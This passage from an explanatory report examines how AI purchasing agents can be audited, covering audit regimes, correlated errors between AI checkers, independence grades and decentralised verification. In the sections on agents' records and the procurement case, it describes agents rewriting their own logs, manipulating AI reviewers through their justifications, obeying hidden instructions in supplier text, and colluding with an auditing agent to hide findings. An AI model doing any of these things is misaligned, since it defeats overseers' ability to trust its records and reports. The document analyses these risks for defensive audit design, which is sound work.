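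Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Delve announced that it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free repeat audits, and its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Delve's response amounts to an admission that some of the audit work was poor. It doesn't establish fraud, and CertPro (2026), summarising the press coverage, noted that no regulator had publicly concluded that Delve committed fraud or issued invalid certificates.

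Whatever the truth about Delve, customers had trouble judging the reports. Large companies appear to have accepted them when vetting suppliers, and at least one listed company cited a Delve-based report in its filings with the US securities regulator, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If Delve's defence is right, the quality of the opinions was the responsibility of the audit firms, which many readers had probably never looked into.

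It is also unclear who would have caught a bad auditor. Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the accountants' professional body, the state licensing boards and the securities regulator each oversee part of the field, but asks who is checking when private companies use these reports to win contracts. IANS advises customers to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests. The French firm could ask the catalogue operator's auditor for this confirmation, but it would still be relying on the auditor's word.

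### Whose auditor counts where

Governments and standards bodies have begun to write rules for AI audits. Most of them leave the choice of auditor to the company.

The most prominent US example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should set up controls on its frontier models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and creates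 no new regulatory requirements.

In December the companies agreed that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

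The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by another auditor, openly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut as well as protecting the public. Both auditors have a commercial interest, but the gap is real. A company could, for instance, hire the consultants who helped design its controls and still call the assessment independent.

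Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised on the bill's wording, so it is not a neutral observer either. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the audits start in 2028. The developer must arrange the audit, whereas in Gujarat the auditor was assigned at random. Publication gives outsiders more than they get under the Accord, where the external auditor reports to the company's own board committee.

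Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a "high-risk" AI system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, the provider does this itself. Some biometric systems need an outside examiner, called a notified body, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products. A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose which one. The body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and it can't sell the provider related advice. A 2026 amendment postponed providers' duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

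The Act does give the European Commission one stronger power. If it needs to investigate a general-purpose model, it can appoint independent experts and demand access for them. The model's developer can't choose these experts, but the power covers models and not whole transactions.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. The company chooses and pays its certifier, which can't also have acted as its consultant on the system under review. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so the French firm could hold one even if it had set its purchasing agent's limit at the wrong figure.

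| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who chooses the auditor | What independence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies' controls on frontier models | Each company | Undefined |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | The developer must arrange the audit | An independent third party |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One provider's system | Usually nobody, as the provider checks itself; otherwise the provider | No economic interest in the system and no related consultancy |
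| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | One organisation's management of AI | The organisation | No consultancy on the same management system |

China gives the state a more direct role. Under its 2023 rules for generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Official technical guidance from 2024 allows the company to do the assessment itself or commission an outside body. Either way, the assessment is meant for the Chinese regulator, and a seller in Brazil has no obvious way to use the result. Leading US and Chinese laboratories also seem unlikely to open their models to assessors answerable to the other country's government.

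None of these schemes covers the ball-bearing purchase. The Accord and the Illinois law would apply to the US laboratory but not to the catalogue operator or either company's agent. Buying industrial parts isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the purchasing agent wouldn't need a conformity assessment.

An agent that screened job applicants would be on the list. The AI Act comes closest to dealing with several companies at once when it requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This resembles the chain of contracts described earlier, with legal backing. But the duty doesn't extend beyond the provider and its suppliers to an unrelated company's agent on the other side of a deal, and the provider still assesses the result itself.

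### Could accreditation make auditors widely accepted?

A defender of third-party audits can reply that other industries have solved the same problem. Suppose the Brazilian seller includes a hardness certificate for the bearings from a local testing laboratory that the French firm has never heard of. The French firm can still rely on the certificate because Brazil's national accreditation body has checked the laboratory's competence, and France's accreditation body has agreed to treat that accreditation as equal to its own.

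Accreditation bodies in dozens of countries have signed the same arrangement, which dates from 2000, and they evaluate one another to keep it credible. The French firm needs to trust only the system that approved the laboratory. Accreditation could work the same way for the French auditor whose report the Brazilian seller rejected earlier. If her accreditation counted in Brazil, the seller's insurer could recognise every auditor in the scheme instead of keeping its own list.

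This reply is right that strangers can come to accept an auditor they don't know, but hardness is unusually easy to certify. Laboratories agree on how to measure it, a second laboratory can repeat the test, and the steel will be just as hard next month. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls AI assessment an open technical and policy challenge, in part because evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to know are notoriously difficult to build. An accreditor can't confirm that an auditor performs a test well until people have agreed on the test.

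Software security is a closer comparison. About thirty countries, not including China, belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, under which they recognise each other's security evaluations of computer products. In 2014 they narrowed its scope, so that members now generally have to recognise only evaluations at the lower levels of depth or against jointly agreed specifications. A deeper evaluation in one country may therefore not count in another. An audit of an agent would have to be fairly deep to be useful, and deep evaluations have been the hardest to get recognised across borders.

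Even financial audits, which have long-established standards, have not always been accepted across borders. For more than a decade, the US board that oversees auditors could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in New York. It got full access in 2022, after Congress passed a law threatening to bar those companies from US exchanges. An AI auditor would need access to models that both governments regard as strategically important, so agreeing on who may inspect the auditors could well take longer.

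Accreditation for AI auditors is starting locally. California has passed two laws that call for standards for AI auditors and set up a state register, and only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits, the Transparency Coalition reports. Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures could raise the quality of auditors, but each new register also creates another place where auditors from elsewhere may not be accepted until somebody negotiates recognition. ISO/IEC 42006 offers a common base for certifiers, and the accreditation bodies already know how to recognise each other's work, but that recognition would cover only the certification of a company's management.

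Accreditation also leaves the client paying the auditor. Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and their reports improved only after a change in who assigned, paid and checked the auditors. Such reforms are rare. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. When the US Congress overhauled company auditing in 2002, three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal did not become law.

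Desai proposes disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would help a reader spot a conflict of interest, and a review that repeated some of the auditor's tests would also be more likely to catch a bad audit. She also notes that the AICPA, the US accountants' body, now offers SOC 2 examinations paired with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents with quarterly retests. More frequent tests would partly solve the problem of results going out of date, but the client would still choose the tester. Desai warns that costly assessments could shut out smaller developers, and they could shut out a small seller of bearings too.

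Accreditation could plausibly work within a few years for a narrow claim, such as that the purchasing agent stays within its spending limit. A standards body could define the test and the records it needs, accredited laboratories in several countries could run it, and another laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the runs on a frozen copy of the agent. The Brazilian seller could then check a public register and accept a French result without knowing the auditor. It would be relying on a network of auditors working to the same rules, much as the French firm does for the steel, so no single auditor would need everyone's trust. The certificate would still not cover whether the agent bargains honestly.

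## When the auditor shares a model with the agent or relies on its records

Suppose the marketplace copies the Gujarat reforms when it appoints and pays the French firm's auditor, so she has no reason to go easy on anyone. The purchasing agent exchanged 60,000 messages last quarter, too many for her to read, so she has an AI model flag anything odd. She picks the same model and tools that the purchasing agent uses, because they are good and cheap. One catalogue entry falsely states that its prices "already include the maximum discount". The agent treated this as true and never haggled, and the auditor's model does the same when it checks the messages, so it doesn't flag the entry.

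Her evidence has a similar weakness, because the messages come from files that the agent's own software wrote. A fault that corrupted those files would also corrupt what she reads. She could still pass a faulty agent even if she is honest, well paid and independent of every company involved.

### A grade for each kind of independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem (2026) argues that independence should be a matter of degree. He grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence unnoticed.

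| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider that keeps the logs |
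| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invented records before logging them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No trained component, and the auditor has a separate route to the data | Only someone who broke the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. The marketplace's auditor scores 3 for control but 0 for components and 0 for evidence, so her audit gets a 0, the same grade as a report the agent wrote about itself.

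If a supplier won't disclose its components, the grade for components can't go above 1. That rule would affect many audits, since a company selling an auditing tool may not want to reveal whose model it uses. Ghanem also requires a named person to sign the opinion, however much of the work an AI did. Existing rules mostly address control. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, covers the impartiality of certifiers but has no requirements on shared components or on who could have altered the evidence.

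A high grade doesn't make an audit good. An auditor could score 3 on everything and spend the whole month checking the agent's spelling.

### How often two checkers miss the same fault

The cost of sharing a model depends on how often the agent and the auditor miss the same faults. Let p_A be the chance that the agent misses a fault and p_B the chance that the auditor's model misses it. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same faults. Then:

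Chance that both miss = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1−p_A)p_B(1−p_B))

The product p_A p_B is the chance that both miss a fault when their misses are unrelated, and the rest of the formula adds the extra overlap. If each misses 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09, and with ρ = 0.44 the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%.

Out of 1,000 faults, the agent would miss 100. An unrelated auditor would let 10 of those through, but an auditor whose misses have a correlation of 0.44 with the agent's would let 50 through. The second auditor's model still catches 90% of all faults, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure. But it catches only half of the faults the agent missed, which are the ones that matter to the seller.

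The obvious remedy is to hire more auditors. If every pair has the same correlation, the opinions of n auditors are worth this many independent ones:

Effective opinions = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. With ρ = 0.44, two auditors count as 1.4 independent opinions, nine count as 2.0 and a hundred count as 2.2. Adding more auditors can never raise the count above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

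This correlation doesn't determine how many faults would get past a large panel, because two different situations can produce it. In one, all auditors with the shared weakness miss the same 46 or so of every 1,000 faults, so adding auditors barely helps. In the other, faults range smoothly from easy to hard to detect, and each new auditor catches a few more. Ghanem shows that both situations fit the same figures for one and two reviewers, but with nine reviewers, about 46 faults per 1,000 get through in the first and about 9 in the second. Distinguishing them requires results from at least three reviewers on the same faults, and nobody has yet published such a measurement for audits of agents.

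Conventional software has the same problem. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem borrows a measure from engineering, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. An industrial safety standard gives an expected range of roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronics of deliberately different designs. Ghanem estimates that the share is up to 46% for AI models from different companies.

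### Nine judges with about two votes

That estimate and the correlation of 0.44 are based on an experiment with AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority's label counted as correct.

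The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

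Unanimous verdicts are the most worrying for a relying party. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. A seller who received nine clean reports on the purchasing agent would probably assume the risk of error was much lower than 9.1%.

The result held when Kohli changed the task and the instructions. On two other sets of sentences, the nine judges were worth 2.4 and 2.5 independent votes. When they chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and they were worth two votes. When they were asked to reason step by step, the correlation was slightly worse, at 0.46. Cleverer ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

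Some of the correlation probably arises because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the models may share a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Labelling sentences is also very different from auditing a purchase, and Kohli accepts that the correlation may differ for tasks such as code review. The panel included models, such as GPT-4o, that newer ones have overtaken, but better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more highly correlated errors.

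*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a deeper objection, arguing that correlation has no single correct value because it depends on what the researcher counts as coincidence. If some questions are hard, even unrelated models will fail on the same ones, and much of the apparent correlation disappears once the analysis accounts for difficulty. Kohli accounted for difficulty by measuring how much people disagreed on each question, and found that it explained about 7% of the gap in the main test and at most about a third in any version. But questions that people disagree on aren't always hard for models.

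An auditor may miss a fault because it shares training with the agent or because the fault is hard for any model to detect. The seller loses the same amount either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because switching to another company's model won't help much in the second case.

### Would a model from another company help?

Using the same model for both the agent and the auditor is clearly a bad idea. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, making ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, and with the same 10% miss rates as before, 71 of 1,000 faults would get past both the agent and the auditor, compared with 50 at a correlation of 0.44. The two correlations come from different tasks, so the comparison is only a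 rough guide. It suggests that using a different model would help, but that far more faults would still get through than the 10 expected with an unrelated auditor.

Two models from the same company seem only somewhat more likely to share errors than two from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Coming from the same company raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points in one collection of models and 2.2 in another. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested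 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models, with no clear extra correlation within a family.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the strongest evidence against relying on model diversity. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

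Suppose the purchasing agent misses 10% of faults, and an auditor's model from the same family also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses. By the formula, 42 of every 1,000 faults get past both. If the auditor switches to a model from another family, and the correlation drops to 0.26, 33 faults get past both as long as the new model is just as accurate. If the new model misses 20%, 51 get past both, which is worse than with the same-family model even though the new model is more independent of the agent.

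Experiments on code review support this. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested how well one model could review and revise programs written by another. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by Codex GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. An auditor only reports faults and doesn't fix them, but false alarms from a weaker reviewer would still waste people's time.

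There is also good evidence for using an auditor from a different model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that a model was most useful for checking answers from other families. Stronger models were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model. This may not conflict with Gorbett and colleagues, who tested claims that neither model had written and noted that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work. An auditor who reads the purchasing agent's explanation for accepting a price is in the situation Lu and colleagues studied, while one who only checks a catalogue entry is closer to Gorbett and colleagues' experiment.

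*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%, the best result of any pair, but still missed 65 of the 150 errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been chance, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

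The auditor in the marketplace should therefore avoid the agent's own model and look for the most accurate checker she can afford. If two are about equally good, she should choose one from a different model family than the agent's. She should also test the checkers on faults she has planted herself, because she can't infer their miss rates on catalogue tricks from their general reputations.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a simple additional test that works without knowing the right answers. The auditor can ask both models whether the approval came before the order, and separately whether it came after. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if both models do so, they share an error. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this test alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. It can't catch two models that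 consistently accept the same false claim, as with the maximum discount.

For some questions, she needs no AI model. A short program can compare every payment with the spending limit and the time of approval, and the wording of a catalogue entry cannot change its findings. Ghanem allows such a program the top grade for components if it reads the data by a separate route. If it uses the agent's own connection and that connection returns only the first 100 payments, neither will receive the 101st. The program also checks only the rules somebody thought to write down, so it would have approved all ten of the €19,000 orders in the earlier example.

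### When the agent keeps its own records

A better auditor doesn't help if the records it relies on are false. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared AI agents with operating systems, which normally keep an audit trail that the audited program can't change. They tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents. Each agent writes its own session record to files that its tools can modify. In the most permissive mode, two of the three could rewrite their own record. When resuming a saved session, all three accepted a forged entry without checking where it came from.

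The researchers tested whether anything would stop an agent from changing its record, and didn't study how often agents do so of their own accord. Their results apply to particular versions of three coding tools, all running one model without a person at the keyboard. A purchasing agent could have better record-keeping, and a company could fix these tools. Still, an auditor who receives such a file can't tell from the file alone whether it is complete or genuine. This weakens even the opinion of an auditor who can read everything, because access doesn't show that the records are true.

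An AI reviewer may also be open to manipulation by the agent it reviews. Claude Code and Codex CLI can each use a model to decide whether to permit a risky action, and Li and colleagues found that this model reads text the agent controls. In Codex CLI, that text includes the agent's justification for the action. The researchers did not try to trick these reviewers, so they did not measure how easy manipulation would be. The marketplace's auditor has the same problem if her model reads the purchasing agent's account of why it stopped haggling.

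Li and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only log of every tool call outside the agent and linking each action to the input that caused it. In the case of the false discount, that link would have led the auditor straight to the catalogue entry. Tamper-evident logs of this kind can earn an audit a 2 for evidence, but a 3 requires records from software whose identity the hardware can attest.

The French firm can get part of the benefit more simply by having the auditor compare the firm's copy of the messages between the two agents with the seller's copy. If the copies differ, at least one is wrong. This comparison doesn't cover what the purchasing agent did internally or with other suppliers. It also requires that the seller agree to share its copy and that the two sides haven't colluded.

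### A procurement agent under four audits

Ghanem puts the three grades together in a worked case about an agent much like the French firm's. It compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, flags mismatches and drafts findings. Four things can go wrong:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning.
- A duplicate invoice arrives with different payment details.
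- An operator rewrites the log of warnings afterwards.
- The agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to hide a finding.

The model estimates how often an audit would expose a fault that the agent missed as the chance that the auditor catches it times the chance that the auditor reports it. The estimate is zero if the evidence is too weak to show that kind of fault.

An internal audit team might run a second agent on the same model and read the provider's logs. Ghanem assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. With a miss rate of 10%, the second agent would catch 9.9% of the faults that the first missed. He also assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so it would report 5.9% of those faults. That figure applies only to the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice. The audit never finds the other two faults because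 the provider's logs can't reveal them.

| Audit | Modelled chance of exposing a fault the agent missed |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 5.9% for two kinds of fault, 0% for the other two |
| External firm, same model, tamper-evident records | 8.9% for the hardest kind of fault |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 51.6% for the hardest kind of fault |
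| External firm, different components, attested records | 77.3% for the hardest kind of fault |

Outside auditors who use the same model do barely better than the internal team's 5.9%, while an internal team with different components does almost six times as well as the outsiders. If the same were true of real audits, it would be a mistake for companies to spend their whole budget on an outside firm's reputation.

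Ghanem calculated these percentages from assumed values, not measurements, and he warns against quoting them as expected detection rates for any real system. In his sensitivity tests, the 5.9% ranged from 2.0% to 15.7% as he varied the share of common misses between 80% and 95% and the chance of reporting between 40% and 80%. The 51.6% assumes that different components share only 5% of their misses. If they share as many as models from different companies do, it falls to 30.6%.

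The ranking is more robust than the numbers, but it also has limits. Ghanem varied the miss rate from 2% to 30% and moved the assumed effects of sharing components closer together. Higher grades still tended to go with better detection across all the possible combinations. But the exact order of his eight named audits changed once the differences between components shrank by half, and sometimes sooner. The advantage of different components over outside control therefore comes largely from the assumptions, and the experiments on model families suggest that changing supplier may achieve less than the top figures imply.

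The 0% finding is firmer because it doesn't depend on a correlation estimate. If an operator can rewrite the log without leaving a trace, no auditor who relies only on that log will notice the change, however independent or clever she is. Ghanem proposes planting the four kinds of fault in test agents and having auditors with different grades look for them. Until someone does this, the case is best used to find gaps in a planned audit.

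### Should the lowest grade decide?

The rule that the lowest grade counts makes most sense when somebody is trying to cheat, because a dishonest seller needs only one weak point. If the seller controls the auditor, she will sign anything. If she uses the agent's model, the seller can hide a fault that the model is known to miss. If the seller can rewrite the logs, it controls what she reads. An average would hide these weak points. The marketplace's auditor, with her grades of 3, 0 and 0, would average 1, and readers could take her audit for a weak check when it may not be a check at all.

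Ghanem compared the lowest-grade rule with an average of the three grades for all 64 possible combinations, using his own model as the standard. The average gave too much credit in 92% of cases and the lowest grade in 27%. Multiplying the grades gave too much credit in 16% of cases, but it gave too little credit more often than the lowest grade did. The comparison therefore supports pessimism more than it supports the lowest-grade rule in particular.

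One problem is that the grades have no common unit. A 1 for control means a second team in the same organisation, and a 1 for components means a different version of the same model, but nobody has shown that these are equally bad. In an audit graded 1 for control, 2 for components and 3 for evidence, the rule identifies control as the main weakness. But the components do more damage, because the auditor catches only 51% of what the agent missed, while the assumed chance of reporting is 60%.

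Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely. In the model, those with an overall grade of 1 ranged from 0% to 51.6%. Suppose the Brazilian seller can choose between an audit graded 2 for control, components and evidence, and another graded 1 for control and 3 for the other two. The first ranks higher under the rule, but the model gives the first 45.8% and the second 51.6%. The seller would do better to look at all three grades, which is why Ghanem wants every report to publish them.

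The overall grade also doesn't show what to fix first. If the French firm started with a 1 on everything, its overall grade would stay at 1 whether it chose a regulator-appointed auditor, entirely different components, or better evidence. Only better evidence would improve the worst case, from 0% to 17.4%. With either of the other two, the provider's logs would still hide two of the four faults.

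The rule also ignores false alarms. An auditor who flagged every order would never miss a fault, but the French firm's staff would soon stop reading her reports. Ghanem acknowledges that his model has no term for false findings and therefore always favours more auditing. He asks auditors to publish their false-alarm rate alongside their detection rate where they have measured both. This would help the seller more than a more precise grade.

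A 0 for control, components or evidence is still a useful warning and should make the seller ask what the audit could have found, but a 2 isn't enough reason to ship. It also matters who does the grading. One provider of verification services has given its own systems a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence, and Ghanem points out that such a self-assessment is itself a claim with a 0 for control. The seller would have to be able to check the evidence itself or find someone else to check the grades.

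## The case for decentralised verification and what it assumes

A seller who can check a piece of evidence itself doesn't need anyone else's assessment of it. In decentralised verification, several parties can each carry out or repeat a check, so no one has to rely on a single party's word. If the French firm signs a statement that its purchasing agent may spend up to €20,000, the seller, the payment network and an insurer can all check the signature on their own computers, and they should all get the same answer.

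The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The parties that rely on a cross-platform agent have no auditor they all trust.
2. A single verifier is a point of failure, and an interested party may capture it.
3. The parties can check some claims about the agent themselves.
4. So they should share out the checking instead of leaving it to one verifier.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives single points of failure as its first reason for replacing central auditors with a network of auditors who stake money.

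### Is the lack of a common auditor permanent?

Strangers' agents have no common auditor today, and no existing scheme covers the ball-bearing purchase. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the position that agents in an open network can't be assumed to share an identity provider, an audit mechanism or a reputation system.

The lack of an auditor everyone trusts is a result of present institutions, and it could change. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on, and standards bodies can write such standards. Accreditation could make a narrow certificate acceptable in many countries, as it already does for certificates of steel hardness.

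Other obstacles come from conflicting interests and will probably last longer. A seller will still want to hide its lowest price from an auditor the buyer pays, and the US and Chinese governments will still be wary of each other's assessors. Better institutions can reduce these conflicts. If the only argument for decentralised verification is that no auditor is trusted by everyone, that argument could weaken within a few years for simple claims such as a spending limit.

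### Would more verifiers be safer?

If a single verifier goes offline, every deal that needs its approval stops. Clients can also influence their auditors, as they did in the Gujarat experiment, but the remedy there was more central control. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting clients influence auditors rather than against central verification.

Whether extra verifiers help depends on how their answers combine and whether they fail independently. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of being captured, and only a captured auditor would pass a bad agent. If three out of five independent auditors must approve, the chance that a bad agent gets through falls to under 1%. If the agent's owner can hire all five and show the seller any favourable report, the chance rises to 41%. If all five work through one compliance platform that also has a 10% chance of being captured, and capturing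 it captures them all, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single auditor. Kohli's nine AI judges had a milder form of this problem because they shared errors.

### What the parties can check for themselves

The seller mainly wants to know whether the agent had authority to place the order, which is a fairly good candidate for self-checking. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that records a person's authorisation and then adds a signed entry each time one agent hands the task to another. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can verify the chain offline. The seller could confirm that somebody at the French firm started the job, and see every agent it passed through, without asking an auditor.

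According to the survey, even when a chain is valid, cryptography alone doesn't show whether each agent passed on less authority than it received, or whether untrusted text influenced the action. A hidden instruction in a catalogue could therefore lead an agent to place a bad order whose signatures are all valid. Many firms also lack the necessary records. The survey cites a 2026 poll in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

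The parties can check signatures, sums and fixed rules themselves, but they can't check the quality of a judgement in the same way. A blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, can stop anyone from later altering the catalogue entry about the "maximum discount". But as Zhu and colleagues point out, it can't determine whether retrieved information is true or whether an AI model's reasoning is correct.

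### Several auditors could also fill the gap

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Say the French firm's insurer trusts an auditor in Lyon, the seller trusts one in São Paulo, and the payment network trusts its own. If all three auditors examine the purchasing agent, each relying party gets an opinion it accepts without checking anything itself, even though no auditor has everyone's trust. Digital certificates can work in a similar way. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes separate certificate authorities that recognise each other without a common authority above them.

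The argument therefore also has to assume that repeating a check is cheaper or more convincing than paying several auditors. This is clearly true for the signed mandate. Three audits at €10,000 each would cost the firm €30,000, and a new seller in Japan might want a fourth. A computer can verify a signature in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, which suits two strangers who want to close a deal in five minutes.

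The extra premise fails when the question is whether the agent bargains honestly. If ten parties each tried to find out, they would have no agreed test, and most of them wouldn't have access to the model. The argument supports sharing out the checks that people can repeat and leaving the rest to auditors, perhaps several of them.

### The oracle problem

Even a check that anyone can repeat needs data that somebody has to supply. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) examines this problem for marketplaces and other closed spaces that set their own admission rules. A marketplace might promise to admit every seller that meets its published conditions, then quietly reject one that competes with the marketplace's own brand. Outsiders would want evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word.

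Kroehl rejects three possible certifiers for such evidence because the evidence has to stay credible for years. A person may leave, sell the company or lose the signing key. A single blockchain can halt, censor entries or split in two. A single running service can be shut down, seized or broken into.

He would replace the certifier with published conditions, but this raises what he calls the oracle problem. If a condition reads "enough independent companies have adopted the scheme", someone must count the companies and judge whether they are independent. Whoever counts them can decide the result by misreporting it, and so becomes the new central authority.

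Kroehl's answer is to make the measurement a fixed calculation. The operator of the scheme publishes the data in permanent storage and records a digital fingerprint of it on several blockchains. Anyone can then download the data, compare it with the fingerprint and repeat the calculation, which gives a positive result only if five conditions hold at once. With the thresholds planned for real use, they are:

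- At least 31 days have passed since the thresholds were fixed, without a valid veto.
- At least 101 participating companies pass a filter for false identities.
- These companies form at least four independent clusters.
- No company has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33% of the weight.

The clusters are meant to stop one owner from posing as many companies. Two companies go in the same cluster if at least 80% of the parties that have endorsed either one have endorsed both. If two companies have ten endorsers each and share nine, they have eleven endorsers in all, and the overlap is 9/11, or 82%, so they count as one cluster. If they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 67%, and they may count as two. An attacker who knows the rule could try to stay just below the threshold.

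The five conditions also overlap. The last one caps each cluster at 33% of the weight, so three clusters can hold at most 99%, and any result that meets this condition must already have at least four clusters.

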